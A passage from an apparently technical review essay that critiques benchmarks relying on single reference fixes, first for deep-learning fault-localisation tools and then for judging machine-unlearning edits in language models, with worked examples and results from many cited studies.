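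Adding alternative fixes hardly changed the ranking. DeepFD came first and DeepDiagnosis last both times, and the only difference was that Neuralint moved ahead of UMLAUT, with which it had been tied. DeepFD's lead over Neuralint was not statistically significant even with the alternatives ($p = 0.063$), though its leads over the other two were. The single reference was therefore almost as useful for choosing a tool, and the alternatives mattered more for judging how good the tools are in absolute terms.

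The size of the gain also depends on which programs are included. In the 2024 preprint, Humbatova and colleagues used 22 of the 33 faults and reported a larger rise for DeepFD, from 0.31 to 0.61. The search found no alternatives for 7 of the 11 faults they added later, so the tools' scores on those faults could not change. If a longer search would have found alternatives for some of them, the journal version understates the effect of accepting alternatives.

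A single reference can't be the whole reason for the low scores, because the tools' own developers had also used single references and reported much better results. Neuralint's developers found that it detected 71% of the faults in their set of programs, and DeepDiagnosis's developers reported 87% and 68% on two sets. The choice of faults apparently made at least as much difference as the number of references. In April 2026, the speaker in the *Session 1 Opening Keynote* (2026) at AST, a software-testing conference, still treated how effective and reliable such tools are in practice as an open question.

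### The best of many matches

With references $G_1, \dots, G_n$, one of which is the original, each tool's new recall on a fault is

$$\max_i \frac{|L \cap G_i|}{|G_i|}.$$

The best recall across all the references can't be lower than recall against the original fix alone, whatever the tool named and whatever the alternatives are, so a rise in average recall is not by itself evidence that the tools had been right all along. Precision offers some protection because it can fall, since Humbatova and colleagues averaged it over the references that gave the best recall. On one real fault, Neuralint's recall rose from 0.4 to 0.5 while its precision dropped from 0.67 to 0.33.

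A small calculation shows how much a guesser gains from extra references. Suppose that there are 12 types of fault, as in the benchmark, and that a tool names two at random. If the only reference patch changes one type, the tool hits it with probability 2/12, or 17%. Now let the benchmark accept four fixes, each of which changes a different single type. The tool misses all of them only if both of its picks come from the other eight types:

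$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1 - \frac{8}{12} \cdot \frac{7}{11} \approx 0.58.$$

The guesser's expected recall has gone from 0.17 to 0.58 without any improvement in its guesses. With eight such fixes it would be 0.91.

The actual alternatives help a guesser less than this. Many of the 53 overlap, so they don't amount to 53 separate chances, and a fix that changes three types is harder to match in full than one that changes a single type. But DeepFD names more than two types and chooses from only five. It named 3.2 types on average for the 13 seeded faults in the preprint. If two different single-type fixes both fall within its five types, a random list of three misses both only one time in ten.

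Humbatova and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, the score that random lists would get against the same references. Their preprint does print each tool's answers for the 22 faults, which is enough to calculate a baseline against the single reference. Random lists of the same lengths as DeepFD's, drawn from its five types, would match 5.4 of the 13 seeded faults on average, while DeepFD matched 4. On the 9 real faults, such lists would have an average recall of 0.29, against DeepFD's 0.30. With so few faults, DeepFD may still have some skill, but its recall of 0.31 is not evidence of it. Random lists would also score higher with the alternatives included, so the rise to 0.61 can't be credited to DeepFD until someone measures how much random lists would gain. That calculation needs the underlying data, because the published tables don't list the alternatives individually.

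The same answers show that recall rose easily when alternative fixes were counted. In 25 cases, the fault had alternative fixes and the tool named at least one type but did not fully match the reference patch. Recall rose in 19 of these. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT gained little, mainly because they seldom named any type. DeepDiagnosis gave no usable answer for 15 of the 22 faults, and UMLAUT gave none for 14.

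If nearly any answer is right, finding a right one takes no skill, and the score no longer separates good tools from bad ones. This is a problem even if the gains are deserved because many different settings can fix the same program.

The credit given for one of the digit recognisers looks doubtful for another reason. Its seeded fault is a bad choice of initial values, but DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT both identified only the learning rate as faulty. Their recall went from 0 to 0.5, so the best match must have been a fix that changes the learning rate and one other type of setting. If any recorded fix had changed the learning rate alone, their recall would have been 1, and the search does begin by trying each change on its own. A developer who followed the advice and made the learning rate ten times larger or smaller would not have matched the reference patch. The other change may have produced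 the whole improvement.

Humbatova and colleagues also combine the two scores into one, $F_3$, which counts recall as three times as important as precision:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{9 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The study uses $F_3$, which favors recall over precision, on the grounds that a developer would rather check a few false leads than miss the fault. But a tool that named all 12 fault types every time would always have a recall of 1 and, if layers don't count, an average $F_3$ of about 0.57 over the 33 original reference patches. DeepFD, the best of the four tools, reached only 0.49, even with all the alternative patches counted.

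### A language model and a random search

In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, a follow-up by the same group, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave the 22 faults from the preprint to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 read each program and listed possible faults in plain English, and one of the researchers translated the lists into fault types. GPT-4's average recall was 0.84 against the single reference and 0.91 with the alternatives.

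GPT-4's answers listed about 6.5 items per fault, but only some of the items named a definite fault. In the sample answers that Kim and colleagues print for the 13 seeded faults, GPT-4 named 3.3 fault types on average, about as many as DeepFD. It found the reference patch's type in all 13, whereas random lists of that length, drawn from the study's 16 types, would have found about three, so chance can't explain the result. The single reference didn't lower GPT-4's recall on the seeded faults, which was already perfect. A tool could therefore do well on this part of the benchmark without any alternative references, and DeepFD's low score there probably had more to do with its diagnoses than with the reference patches.

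GPT-4 may have benefited from having seen the original programs in training. Kim and colleagues point out that the seeded faults can't have been in its training data. But the working originals may have been, since exercises with digits, small photographs and news stories are standard, and a faulty setting is easier to spot if the usual one is familiar. SWE-bench raises the same concern, because models may have memorized the developers' patches.

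On the real faults, where GPT-4 had room to improve, the alternatives raised its recall from 0.62 to 0.79. One of the largest gains, from 0.2 to 0.7, came on the fault whose Stack Overflow answer had barely helped. In such a case, one would expect a good diagnosis to disagree with the reference. But Kim and colleagues also matched each answer with the most similar reference, and they too ran no random baseline for diagnosis.

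They did run one for repair, on 30 faulty programs. Random search simply tries random combinations of settings, here for 20 times as long as the faulty program takes to train, and keeps the best. Its competitors were two advanced methods for tuning settings (HEBO and BOHB), a repair tool called AutoTrainer, and three OpenAI models. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the reference patch's improvement each repair achieved, so 0 means no better than the faulty program and 1 means as good as the reference patch:

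| Repair method | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 |
| Random search | 0.55 |
| HEBO | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 0.45 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.18 |

Random search matched the best of the specialised methods and outperformed the other two. Without that baseline, HEBO's 0.55 might have looked respectable.

Kim and colleagues then measured the share of the reference patch's types of change that also appeared in the repair, which is recall again, applied to repairs instead of diagnoses. Against the single reference, random search and the two tuning methods scored 0.97 on real faults and 0.85 on seeded ones. These scores were high because the successful repairs changed 80% to 90% of all the settings, which nearly always included the right ones. Kim and colleagues call such repairs bloated and note that nobody has yet found an efficient way to trim them, since each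 attempt to remove a change requires more training.

By contrast, the OpenAI models' repairs of seeded faults contained only 18% of the reference patches' types of change, yet the typical repair by GPT-4 worked as well as the reference patch. A benchmark that accepted only the reference patch would have failed most of these repairs even though they worked. This is better evidence for multiple fixes than DeepFD's gain in recall, because Kim and colleagues trained the repaired programs and measured the results, which don't depend on the choice of references. When they added the alternative references, the overlap rose from 18% to 92%.

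Kim and colleagues asked the models for good settings for the task and data, in a request that did not depend on knowing the fault, so the models were not repairing these programs in the ordinary sense. GPT-4's average accuracy was 81% for each of the seven faults in the news-sorting program, apparently because it recommended much the same sound set-up whichever setting DeepCrime had spoiled. This is a good way to get a working network when training takes little compute. It would make no sense for a large language model, where people edit the weights because training again takes so much compute.

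Repairs are also easier for a benchmark to check directly than diagnoses. Anyone can train a repaired program and measure its accuracy, whether or not the repair resembles a known one. A diagnosis such as "the learning rate is wrong" has no accuracy to measure until someone acts on it, for example by changing only the settings that the tool named and training again. Neither study did this for the four diagnostic tools, so the tools' scores still depend on which fixes the search happened to find.

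## When two model edits count as equivalent

An edit to a trained language model is harder to check than a fix for a deep-learning program, because two edited models that give the same answers now may give different ones after a little more training.

### The argument in four premises

The complaint about reference patches carries over to model edits if four premises hold:

1. Many different edits meet the goal.
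2. An edit's score falls as the edit gets further from one particular edit, the reference edit.
3. That distance does not track how well an edit meets the goal.
4. An independent test can recognise the good edits without admitting bad ones.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, some good edits get low scores. Premise 4 concerns the remedy. Without the test it describes, researchers would know that scoring against the reference edit was unfair but would have nothing better to use. All four premises hold for the triangle function, which has two good patches that anyone can check case by case. In larger software, premise 4 is the weak premise because many bad patches pass the tests.

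Every premise except the second depends on the goal, which people who ask for an edit often leave vague. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. This request leaves unclear whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in "the capital of France". Two edits that differ only on this point could both be good under a narrow reading of the request, but a broad reading would rule one out.

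### Four kinds of likeness

Strict equivalence between programs means equal outputs for every input, but two edited models can be alike in at least four ways:

| Kind of likeness | What has to match |
|---|---|
| On the test prompts | The outputs for the prompts that the researchers tried |
| On all prompts | The outputs for every possible prompt |
| In internal representations | The activations that the models compute on the way to an output |
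| After later changes | The outputs once both models have gone through the same further training or other change |

Requiring two model edits to behave alike on all prompts corresponds to the strict definition of equivalence for programs. That definition is usually enough for a program, which stays the same until a person rewrites it. A patch can leave old code in place too. When the deletion tool added `if (true) return;` to the charting library, the drawing code remained below it, and removing that line would bring the charts back. But a developer can read the line and see what removing it would do. Further training changes a model's weights automatically, and developers can't tell from the weights what a change will bring back.

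A test covers only a tiny sample of possible prompts, so two edits that agree on the sample may differ on other prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive $10^{50}$ different prompts of just ten pieces. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that models with low accuracy on direct questions could still retain the knowledge. With five unlearning methods, and for most of the models in the study, the knowledge was easier to recover through questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as asking which US state the Space Needle is in, which takes "Seattle" as a middle step.

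### A model with two weights

Even agreement on every prompt leaves something out. Consider a model with one input $x$ and two weights:

$$\text{output} = w_2 \times w_1 \times x, \qquad w_1 = 5, \quad w_2 = 1.$$

The model multiplies its input by 5. If this 5 is the knowledge to remove, then $w_1$ holds the knowledge and $w_2$ only passes it on. Setting either $w_1$ or $w_2$ to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, so the two edited models are equivalent as programs. They differ internally, because the intermediate value $w_1 x$ is still $5x$ after the edit to $w_2$ but 0 after the edit to $w_1$.

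Suppose later training sets $w_2$ to 1, perhaps because another task requires it. If the edit had set $w_2$ to 0, the output returns to $5x$. This kind of edit is suppression, which hides knowledge from the outputs while the weights still hold it. If the edit had instead set $w_1$ to 0, the output stays at 0. This is erasure, which removes the knowledge from the weights. A recovery test is meant to distinguish the two by checking whether the knowledge returns after further training or another later change.

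Training on the forgotten answers themselves would bring the 5 back in either case, because it can teach a model something it never knew. With the usual squared-error loss, a small training step towards the old answers changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This sum is 25 when only $w_2$ is 0 and 1 when only $w_1$ is 0, so the suppressed knowledge at first returns 25 times as fast. Knowledge returning after such training is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless it returns faster than a model without the knowledge would learn it.

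In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) created a similar situation in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature while keeping the compressing weights fixed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its ability to detect the feature fell to 0.505. Restoring one number in the output layer raised it to 0.815. When training could also change the compressing weights, restoring that number left detection at 0.501. More flexible detectors still found traces of the feature inside the network, so erasure can be partial.

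Samanta and colleagues also show that a recovery test can mislead if it checks only whether the output grew, and not whether it appears for the right inputs. Another change to the output layer made the network's output for the feature strong again, but mostly for inputs that lacked the feature, and the detection score fell to 0.159.

### Distance between weights

The two-weight model also shows why distance between weights is a poor measure of how alike two models are. Multiplying $w_1$ by any nonzero $c$ and dividing $w_2$ by $c$ leaves the product unchanged. With $c = 10$, the weights become 50 and 0.1, a distance of about 45 from where they started, and the model still multiplies every input by 5. Setting $w_2$ to 0 instead moves the weights a distance of only 1 but changes every answer except the one for $x = 0$.

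Suppose a benchmark takes setting $w_1$ to 0 as its reference edit and scores other models by their distance from it:

| Model | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Output if $w_2$ returns to 1 | Distance from the reference edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5 | 1 | $5x$ | $5x$ | 5 |
| $w_2$ set to 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $5x$ | 5.1 |
| $w_1$ set to 0 (reference edit) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_1$ set to 0, then rescaled with $c = 0.1$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

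The unedited model still has all the knowledge, yet it scores better than both the suppressed model and a model whose edit erased the knowledge as completely as the reference edit did. Premise 3 clearly holds for this score.

Real networks have the same freedom. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains that in networks with ReLU, a common activation function, scaling up the weights into a neuron and scaling down the weights out of it by the same positive factor leaves the function unchanged. Swapping two neurons along with their connections also leaves it unchanged, and a layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orderings. According to *Hyper-Representations* (2024), this makes notions of distance between networks "murky". *Perspective* (2017) suggests that a more rigorous measure of distance would account for such symmetries.

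However, edits usually start from the same trained model, and a short period of training is unlikely to shuffle its neurons, so weight distance can be informative. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget some of their training images and found that the edits that best resisted recovery had moved the weights furthest from the original model. Methods they designed to push the weights away from the original resisted recovery better than earlier methods. This is a reason to prefer edits far from the unedited model, but not to prefer edits close to one particular good edit.

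Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, found a similar pattern in networks small enough for people to read the knowledge in the weights. They trained each network to recognise whether any of several combinations of inputs was present, then removed one combination. They measured distance on a scale where 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 means the directions are unrelated. Gradient ascent moved the weights by at most 0.002, and the lost combination came back in 46% of runs within 60 rounds of training on the other combinations alone. Another method, which subtracts the change that extra training on the combination would make, moved the weights by at most 0.017, and the combination came back in 83% of runs under the same training.

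Their third method trained a network to imitate the original on everything except the target. Its weights ended up at a distance of about 1 from the original's, and training on the other combinations never brought the target back. Training on the target brought it back in every run for all three methods. Distance from the original was an imperfect guide to recovery from training on the other combinations. Gradient ascent moved the weights least, but the target came back less often than it did after subtraction.

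Kodama and colleagues also found that, during recovery from the subtraction edit, further training moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the edit, even when the training data did not include the target. They suggest that different pieces of knowledge share parts of the network, so training on one can restore the weights that another depends on.

### Equal accuracy, different activations

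Comparing activations avoids some of the problems with comparing weights, but outputs do not determine activations either. If a network's last internal layer holds two numbers and its output is just the first, the activations (3, 0) and (3, 7) give the same output. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version of this. If some direction in the activations does not affect the output, an edited network can match a retrained one on every example in the data and still differ from it internally. The theorem is modest, as they say, because a difference like the 7 might be a trace of the forgotten data or might mean nothing.

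Yong and colleagues then looked for such differences in practice. In their main experiment, they took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and tried to make it forget aeroplanes. They applied seven unlearning methods and compared the results with networks trained from scratch without any photographs of aeroplanes. Because retraining is partly random, they trained ten of these networks.

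Their measure of internal similarity looks at which images a network represents in similar ways, and compares that pattern between two networks. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the overall scale of the activations, so uniform rescaling can't distort it. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to identify the class of an image from a network's last internal layer. Two of the seven methods badly damaged accuracy on the other classes. The remaining five did as follows:

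| Network | Accuracy on aeroplanes | Accuracy on other classes | Internal similarity to the retrained networks, on aeroplanes | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 | 98% |
| Another retrained network | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 | 45% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 | 46% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 | 75% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 | 70% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.63 | 70% |
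| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 | 83% |

All five methods look like retraining by accuracy alone, but the networks they produce differ internally from retrained ones. Pairs of retrained networks had internal similarities between about 0.78 and 0.84, and every edited network fell below that range. Yong and colleagues ran six internal comparisons on each of the seven methods, and 40 of the 42 results lay clearly outside the normal variation between retrained networks.

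The study shows that accuracy is too weak a test, but it does not show networks whose outputs match fully but whose activations differ. In a privacy test that uses the outputs to infer whether an image was in the training data, the retrained network scored 26%, the SCRUB network 40% and the Amnesiac network 4%. Comparing the outputs more closely would therefore have revealed some of the mismatch.

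The two internal measures also disagree with each other. On similarity, SCRUB's network is less like the retrained networks than the unedited network is, but its probe result is close to a retrained network's. POUR-P does well on similarity and worst on the probe. The probe could identify 45% of the aeroplanes from the activations of a retrained network, which had never trained on any, so a perfect edit need not reduce the probe's accuracy to zero.

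Yong and colleagues ran a recovery test as well, giving four of the edited networks and the retrained ones further training that included five images of the forgotten class. The question was how many rounds each needed to recognise at least 90% of unseen images of that class:

| Network | Runs that recovered | Rounds needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
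| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The networks edited with SSD and POUR-D recovered the class sooner than the retrained networks and lost less of their ability to recognise the other classes, which suggests that the edits had left some information about the class in place. SCRUB's quick recovery is harder to interpret, because the network stopped recognising any of the other classes.

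Amnesiac was the only one of the four methods that never recovered, yet a score based on internal similarity to the retrained networks would have ranked it last, by a wide margin. This is what we would expect from premise 3 for internal similarity, though with three runs per method it is only suggestive. The experiments covered image classifiers that had to forget a whole class, so they do not show how often the same thing happens in language models.

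### What recovery tests measure

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made models' outputs match, then compared how the models responded to later training. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Next, they trained the bilingual model and a new, randomly initialized model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until each matched them almost exactly.

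Then all three received further training on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as fast as the English-only model. The result was the same when the skill to remove was multiplication and division. So even a nearly perfect match with a retrained model's outputs did not make an edit equivalent to retraining once training resumed. As in the two-weight model, the weights differed in ways that could not be seen in the outputs.

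Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried only partly damaging an unlearned model's weights and then training it to imitate the undamaged version. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained without the unwanted data, while using 60–80% of the computation.

Siddiqui and colleagues define what a fair recovery test should require. Give the edited model and a retrained model the same further training, then measure both on forget-set examples that this training did not include. The edit passes if

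$$\text{accuracy of the edited model} \le \text{accuracy of the retrained model}.$$

The comparison matters because a retrained model can often answer correctly on an example it has never seen. In one experiment, the forget set consisted of unusual aeroplane pictures, and a network retrained without them still recognised about half, having learned from ordinary aeroplanes. Many unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forget set to about the same 50%. When the networks were trained further on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for many of the edited networks but stayed at 50% for the retrained one. With typical pictures, edited and retrained networks behaved alike, so a test using only those pictures would have missed the failure.

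This test still depends on a reference, the retrained model, but uses it only as an upper limit. An edit passes if it stays at or below that limit, whatever its weights and activations, so two very different edits can both pass. Yoon and colleagues likewise recommend comparing recovery test results with those of a retrained model. A separate check must show that the edit did not ruin the model, because a network that recognises nothing would also pass.

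Large language models are usually too expensive to retrain, and without retraining, evidence about them is harder to interpret. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that at least 88% of the original accuracy came back for every method tested on knowledge from the model's original training, as long as the edit had left other abilities largely intact.

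In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) limited the further training to as much data as the forget set contains. One version of gradient ascent lowered a language model's accuracy on the forget set from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on how strongly they applied it, and further training restored it to about 77%. Because that training used the forget set, some of the gain may have been new learning. In other runs, unlearning ruined the model's answers on everything, and further training could restore them but changes to the prompt could not. A collapse in scores therefore does not prove erasure, and an edit that passes one kind of recovery test may fail another.

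Some edits do survive further training. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes JensUn, a method that kept accuracy on forgotten questions at 3% after further training on unrelated data, compared with 23% for its closest competitor. In a harder test, the further training covered two of the five forgotten topics, and accuracy on the other three rose to 15% after 1,000 steps. Recovery tests can therefore separate stronger edits from weaker ones, even if retraining remains the only full comparison.

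The result also depends on the data used for further training. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that related data undid unlearning more than unrelated data did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similarity in sentence form mattered more than a shared topic. One edit showed no recovery of the removed knowledge after training on text about the same topic, but failed after training on sentences with a similar form.

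Researchers cannot try every possible future training run, just as they cannot try every prompt, so an edit that passes the available recovery tests is like a plausible patch. Premise 4 therefore holds only in part, because a well-controlled recovery test can expose a bad edit, but passing it does not guarantee that an edit is good.

### Where suppression is enough

Many people use a language model only through a website or app, sending prompts and receiving text while the weights stay on the company's computers. For them, the two edits to the two-weight model are equivalent as long as the company doesn't change the weights again. If the goal is only to stop these users from obtaining some piece of knowledge, suppression may be enough, and a score that requires matching weights or activations would wrongly mark good edits as failures.

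Several researchers accept some version of this argument. Shankar and colleagues say suppression holds under standard conditions against people who see only the outputs. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, because complete and irreversible removal is hard to guarantee. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding answers is often enough when the goal is to control outputs, though they would not call it unlearning.

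But the argument requires suppression to work on every prompt users might send, and researchers have tried only some of them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that differently worded prompts recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from a model whose weights had not changed since the unlearning. These prompts recovered about twice as much as sampling more varied answers did.

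The company may also change the model itself. *BLUR* (2025) notes that models regained biosecurity knowledge after further training on harmless, general-purpose text, so an ordinary update could undo the edit by accident. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further. Yong and colleagues point out that auditors may also need to look inside a model to check that data is gone.

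A person who asks for data to be deleted under privacy law may want it removed from the model as well as suppressed in its answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable can cause confusion about what unlearning can do to meet legal requirements. A company that relies on suppression would need to retest the model after every update, and those tests would not show whether the weights were safe to publish.

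## Which weights should change: tests with a known storage location

A reference can specify which weights an edit should change. An edit then scores well if it changes the weights that hold the target knowledge and no others, much as a repair tool scores well if it patches the line that the developer patched. This score is fair only if we know which weights hold the knowledge and editing them works better than editing others. Researchers found reasons to doubt that editing those weights works better before they had a good way to identify them.

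### Editing a fact where it is not stored

ROME's developers used causal tracing, which restores activations in noisy runs, to choose which layer to edit, and averaged the results over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers, completes correctly.

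For each fact and layer, they restored the activations of five neighbouring layers and calculated how much of the lost probability returned:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 for the clean sentence and 0.001 for the noisy one. A layer that raised it from 0.001 to 0.462 would have an effect of 0.5. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to write a false answer into the layer and measured how much the probability of that answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

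The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing found the right place to edit, facts with a large effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to rewrite there. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked.

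The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer in the study except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from its failure at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Tracing also added little where scores varied for other reasons. Across four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

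ROME's success in almost every layer matters more for judging reference edits than the missing correlation does. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, which is similar to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. So premise 1 of the argument about reference edits, that many different edits meet the goal, holds when the goal is a new answer.

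Location may still matter for erasure. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a fact layer by layer, and that an edit in one layer can override the others. An override leaves the old fact in the other layers, and further training might bring it back. Their scores measure only the model's answers right after the edit.

### When one weight has to do the job

An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a tool that applies the program-repair loop to trained image classifiers. Arachne starts from an image that the network misclassifies. It looks for weights in the last layer that strongly affect both the error and the output, then searches for new values for them. A repair succeeds if the network then classifies the image correctly and still correctly classifies all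 of 200 images that it got right before.

In 30 attempts on each of three datasets, Arachne succeeded 20% of the time on pictures of clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on small photographs. When the tool chose weights at random instead, it never succeeded. Sohn and colleagues concluded that localisation is necessary for repairing such networks.

The random version had very little chance, however. It changed one weight for each image to be fixed, and each attempt in this experiment involved one image, whereas Arachne's full method could change several weights. The last layer has 2,560 weights in the clothing classifier and 176,128 in the traffic-sign classifier. A fairer comparison is with a version that also changed one weight but chose it by how sensitive the error was to each weight. That version succeeded in 27% of attempts on traffic signs and 20% on photographs, so location matters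 when an edit can change only one weight. Unlearning methods usually change millions, which gives them many more ways to reach the same outputs.

Sohn and colleagues also doubted that a trained network contains faults in the ordinary sense. People introduce faults into code, but a network's mistakes emerge from training, so nobody can document their causes and collect them in a benchmark. A faulty line in a program exists whether or not a tool finds it, whereas researchers had to find a location for knowledge in a language model and then treat that location as the standard.

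### A circular standard

The main example is ConceptVectors, a benchmark from Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. It relies on the structure of the feed-forward layers, which make up much of a language model. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where each value vector $v_j$ is a fixed list of weights and the number $m_j$ depends on the text the model is reading. Multiplying a value vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word predictions gives a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. The top scorers show which words the vector makes more likely. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2, a model from Meta, they include "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry", "wand" and "magic".

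The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 352,256 value vectors, too many for people to read. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top words of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and reviewed the highest-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept the vector only if the model's answers about its concept changed substantially while its answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Successful unlearning of Harry Potter should change the Harry Potter vector so much that its top words are no longer related to him.

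Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. An idealised method called Needle, which is given the location and damages the vector directly, removed the knowledge and made the model harder to trick into revealing it. But Needle's good location score is guaranteed, because it damages the same vector that the benchmark checks.

The noise check does not identify a unique location. In the two-weight model, noise on either weight would spoil the answer, so both would pass the check, although only $w_1$ holds the knowledge. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other vectors for the same concept, and that they deliberately chose concepts with a clear, local trace. An edit could therefore destroy the listed vector but leave a second copy intact, or remove the knowledge in some other way and receive a lower score for it.

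Boglioni and colleagues object that if one method of finding knowledge supplies the standard for judging another, the score measures whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong. Fault localisation partly avoids this problem, because a developer can fix the suspected line and run the program. Editing the suspected weights is a weaker check, because Hase and colleagues found that edits to other weights also succeed.

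The benchmark can still help identify edits that may only have suppressed knowledge. After unlearning, adversarial prompts that got models to give the forgotten answers also made the old concept vectors more active, which suggests that the vectors were still intact and working. An intact vector is therefore a warning sign, but a changed vector is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was erased.

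### Planting the knowledge first

Researchers can avoid the circularity by deciding where the knowledge goes before the model learns it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, a different group from the one that studied distillation, did this with 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The steps were:

1. Train a language model on 90% of the questions, the retain set, and let all its weights change.
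2. Choose 10% of its value vectors at random. Train the model on the remaining 400 questions, the forget set, and let only those vectors change.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing only the planted vectors and once by changing only a different random 10%.

After step 1, the model has not been trained on the forget set, and everything step 2 adds must go into the planted vectors. If location matters for unlearning, the edit to the planted vectors should do better.

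Lee and colleagues measured memory by how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. A model that needs none of the answer scores 1, and one that needs the first eight of ten word pieces scores 0.2. A good edit lowers this score on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. Stronger edits usually lower both scores, so the researchers blended the weights of the edited and unedited models in 21 proportions and plotted the trade-off. They summarised it with the area under the curve, which is at most 1.

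They tested two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 7 billion, and four unlearning methods. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, NPO is negative preference optimisation, DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer, and RMU pushes activations in a random direction. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Method | Llama, planted vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, planted vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
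|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons. They did better in five of eight on a second measure, the amount of forgetting when general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level. All 16 p-values were above 0.3. A smaller experiment with invented personal records also found no clear difference, with areas of 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for the others.

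A high p-value does not prove that two conditions are equal, and five runs per condition, with the spread that Lee and colleagues report, would still be consistent with an advantage of about 0.03 for the planted vectors. Their significance test is also only a rough guide, because it shuffles points along the blended curves, where neighbouring points are nearly the same model. But an advantage of 0.03 would be small next to the differences between methods, which reach 0.13 on Llama and 0.20 on OLMo, so the choice of method matters much more on these measures than the choice of vectors.

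Before this experiment, Lee and colleagues had compared three existing localisation methods with random selection on ordinary fine-tuned models, and randomly selected vectors gave the better trade-off in both models. That result might have meant only that the methods failed to find the right location. In the planted experiment, the right location was known, but targeting it still gave no measurable benefit.

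The number of weights helps explain the contrast with Arachne. Ten percent of the value vectors in Llama 3.1 contain about 188 million weights, and an edit could adjust any of them to offset what the model had learned elsewhere.

### What the other region cannot do

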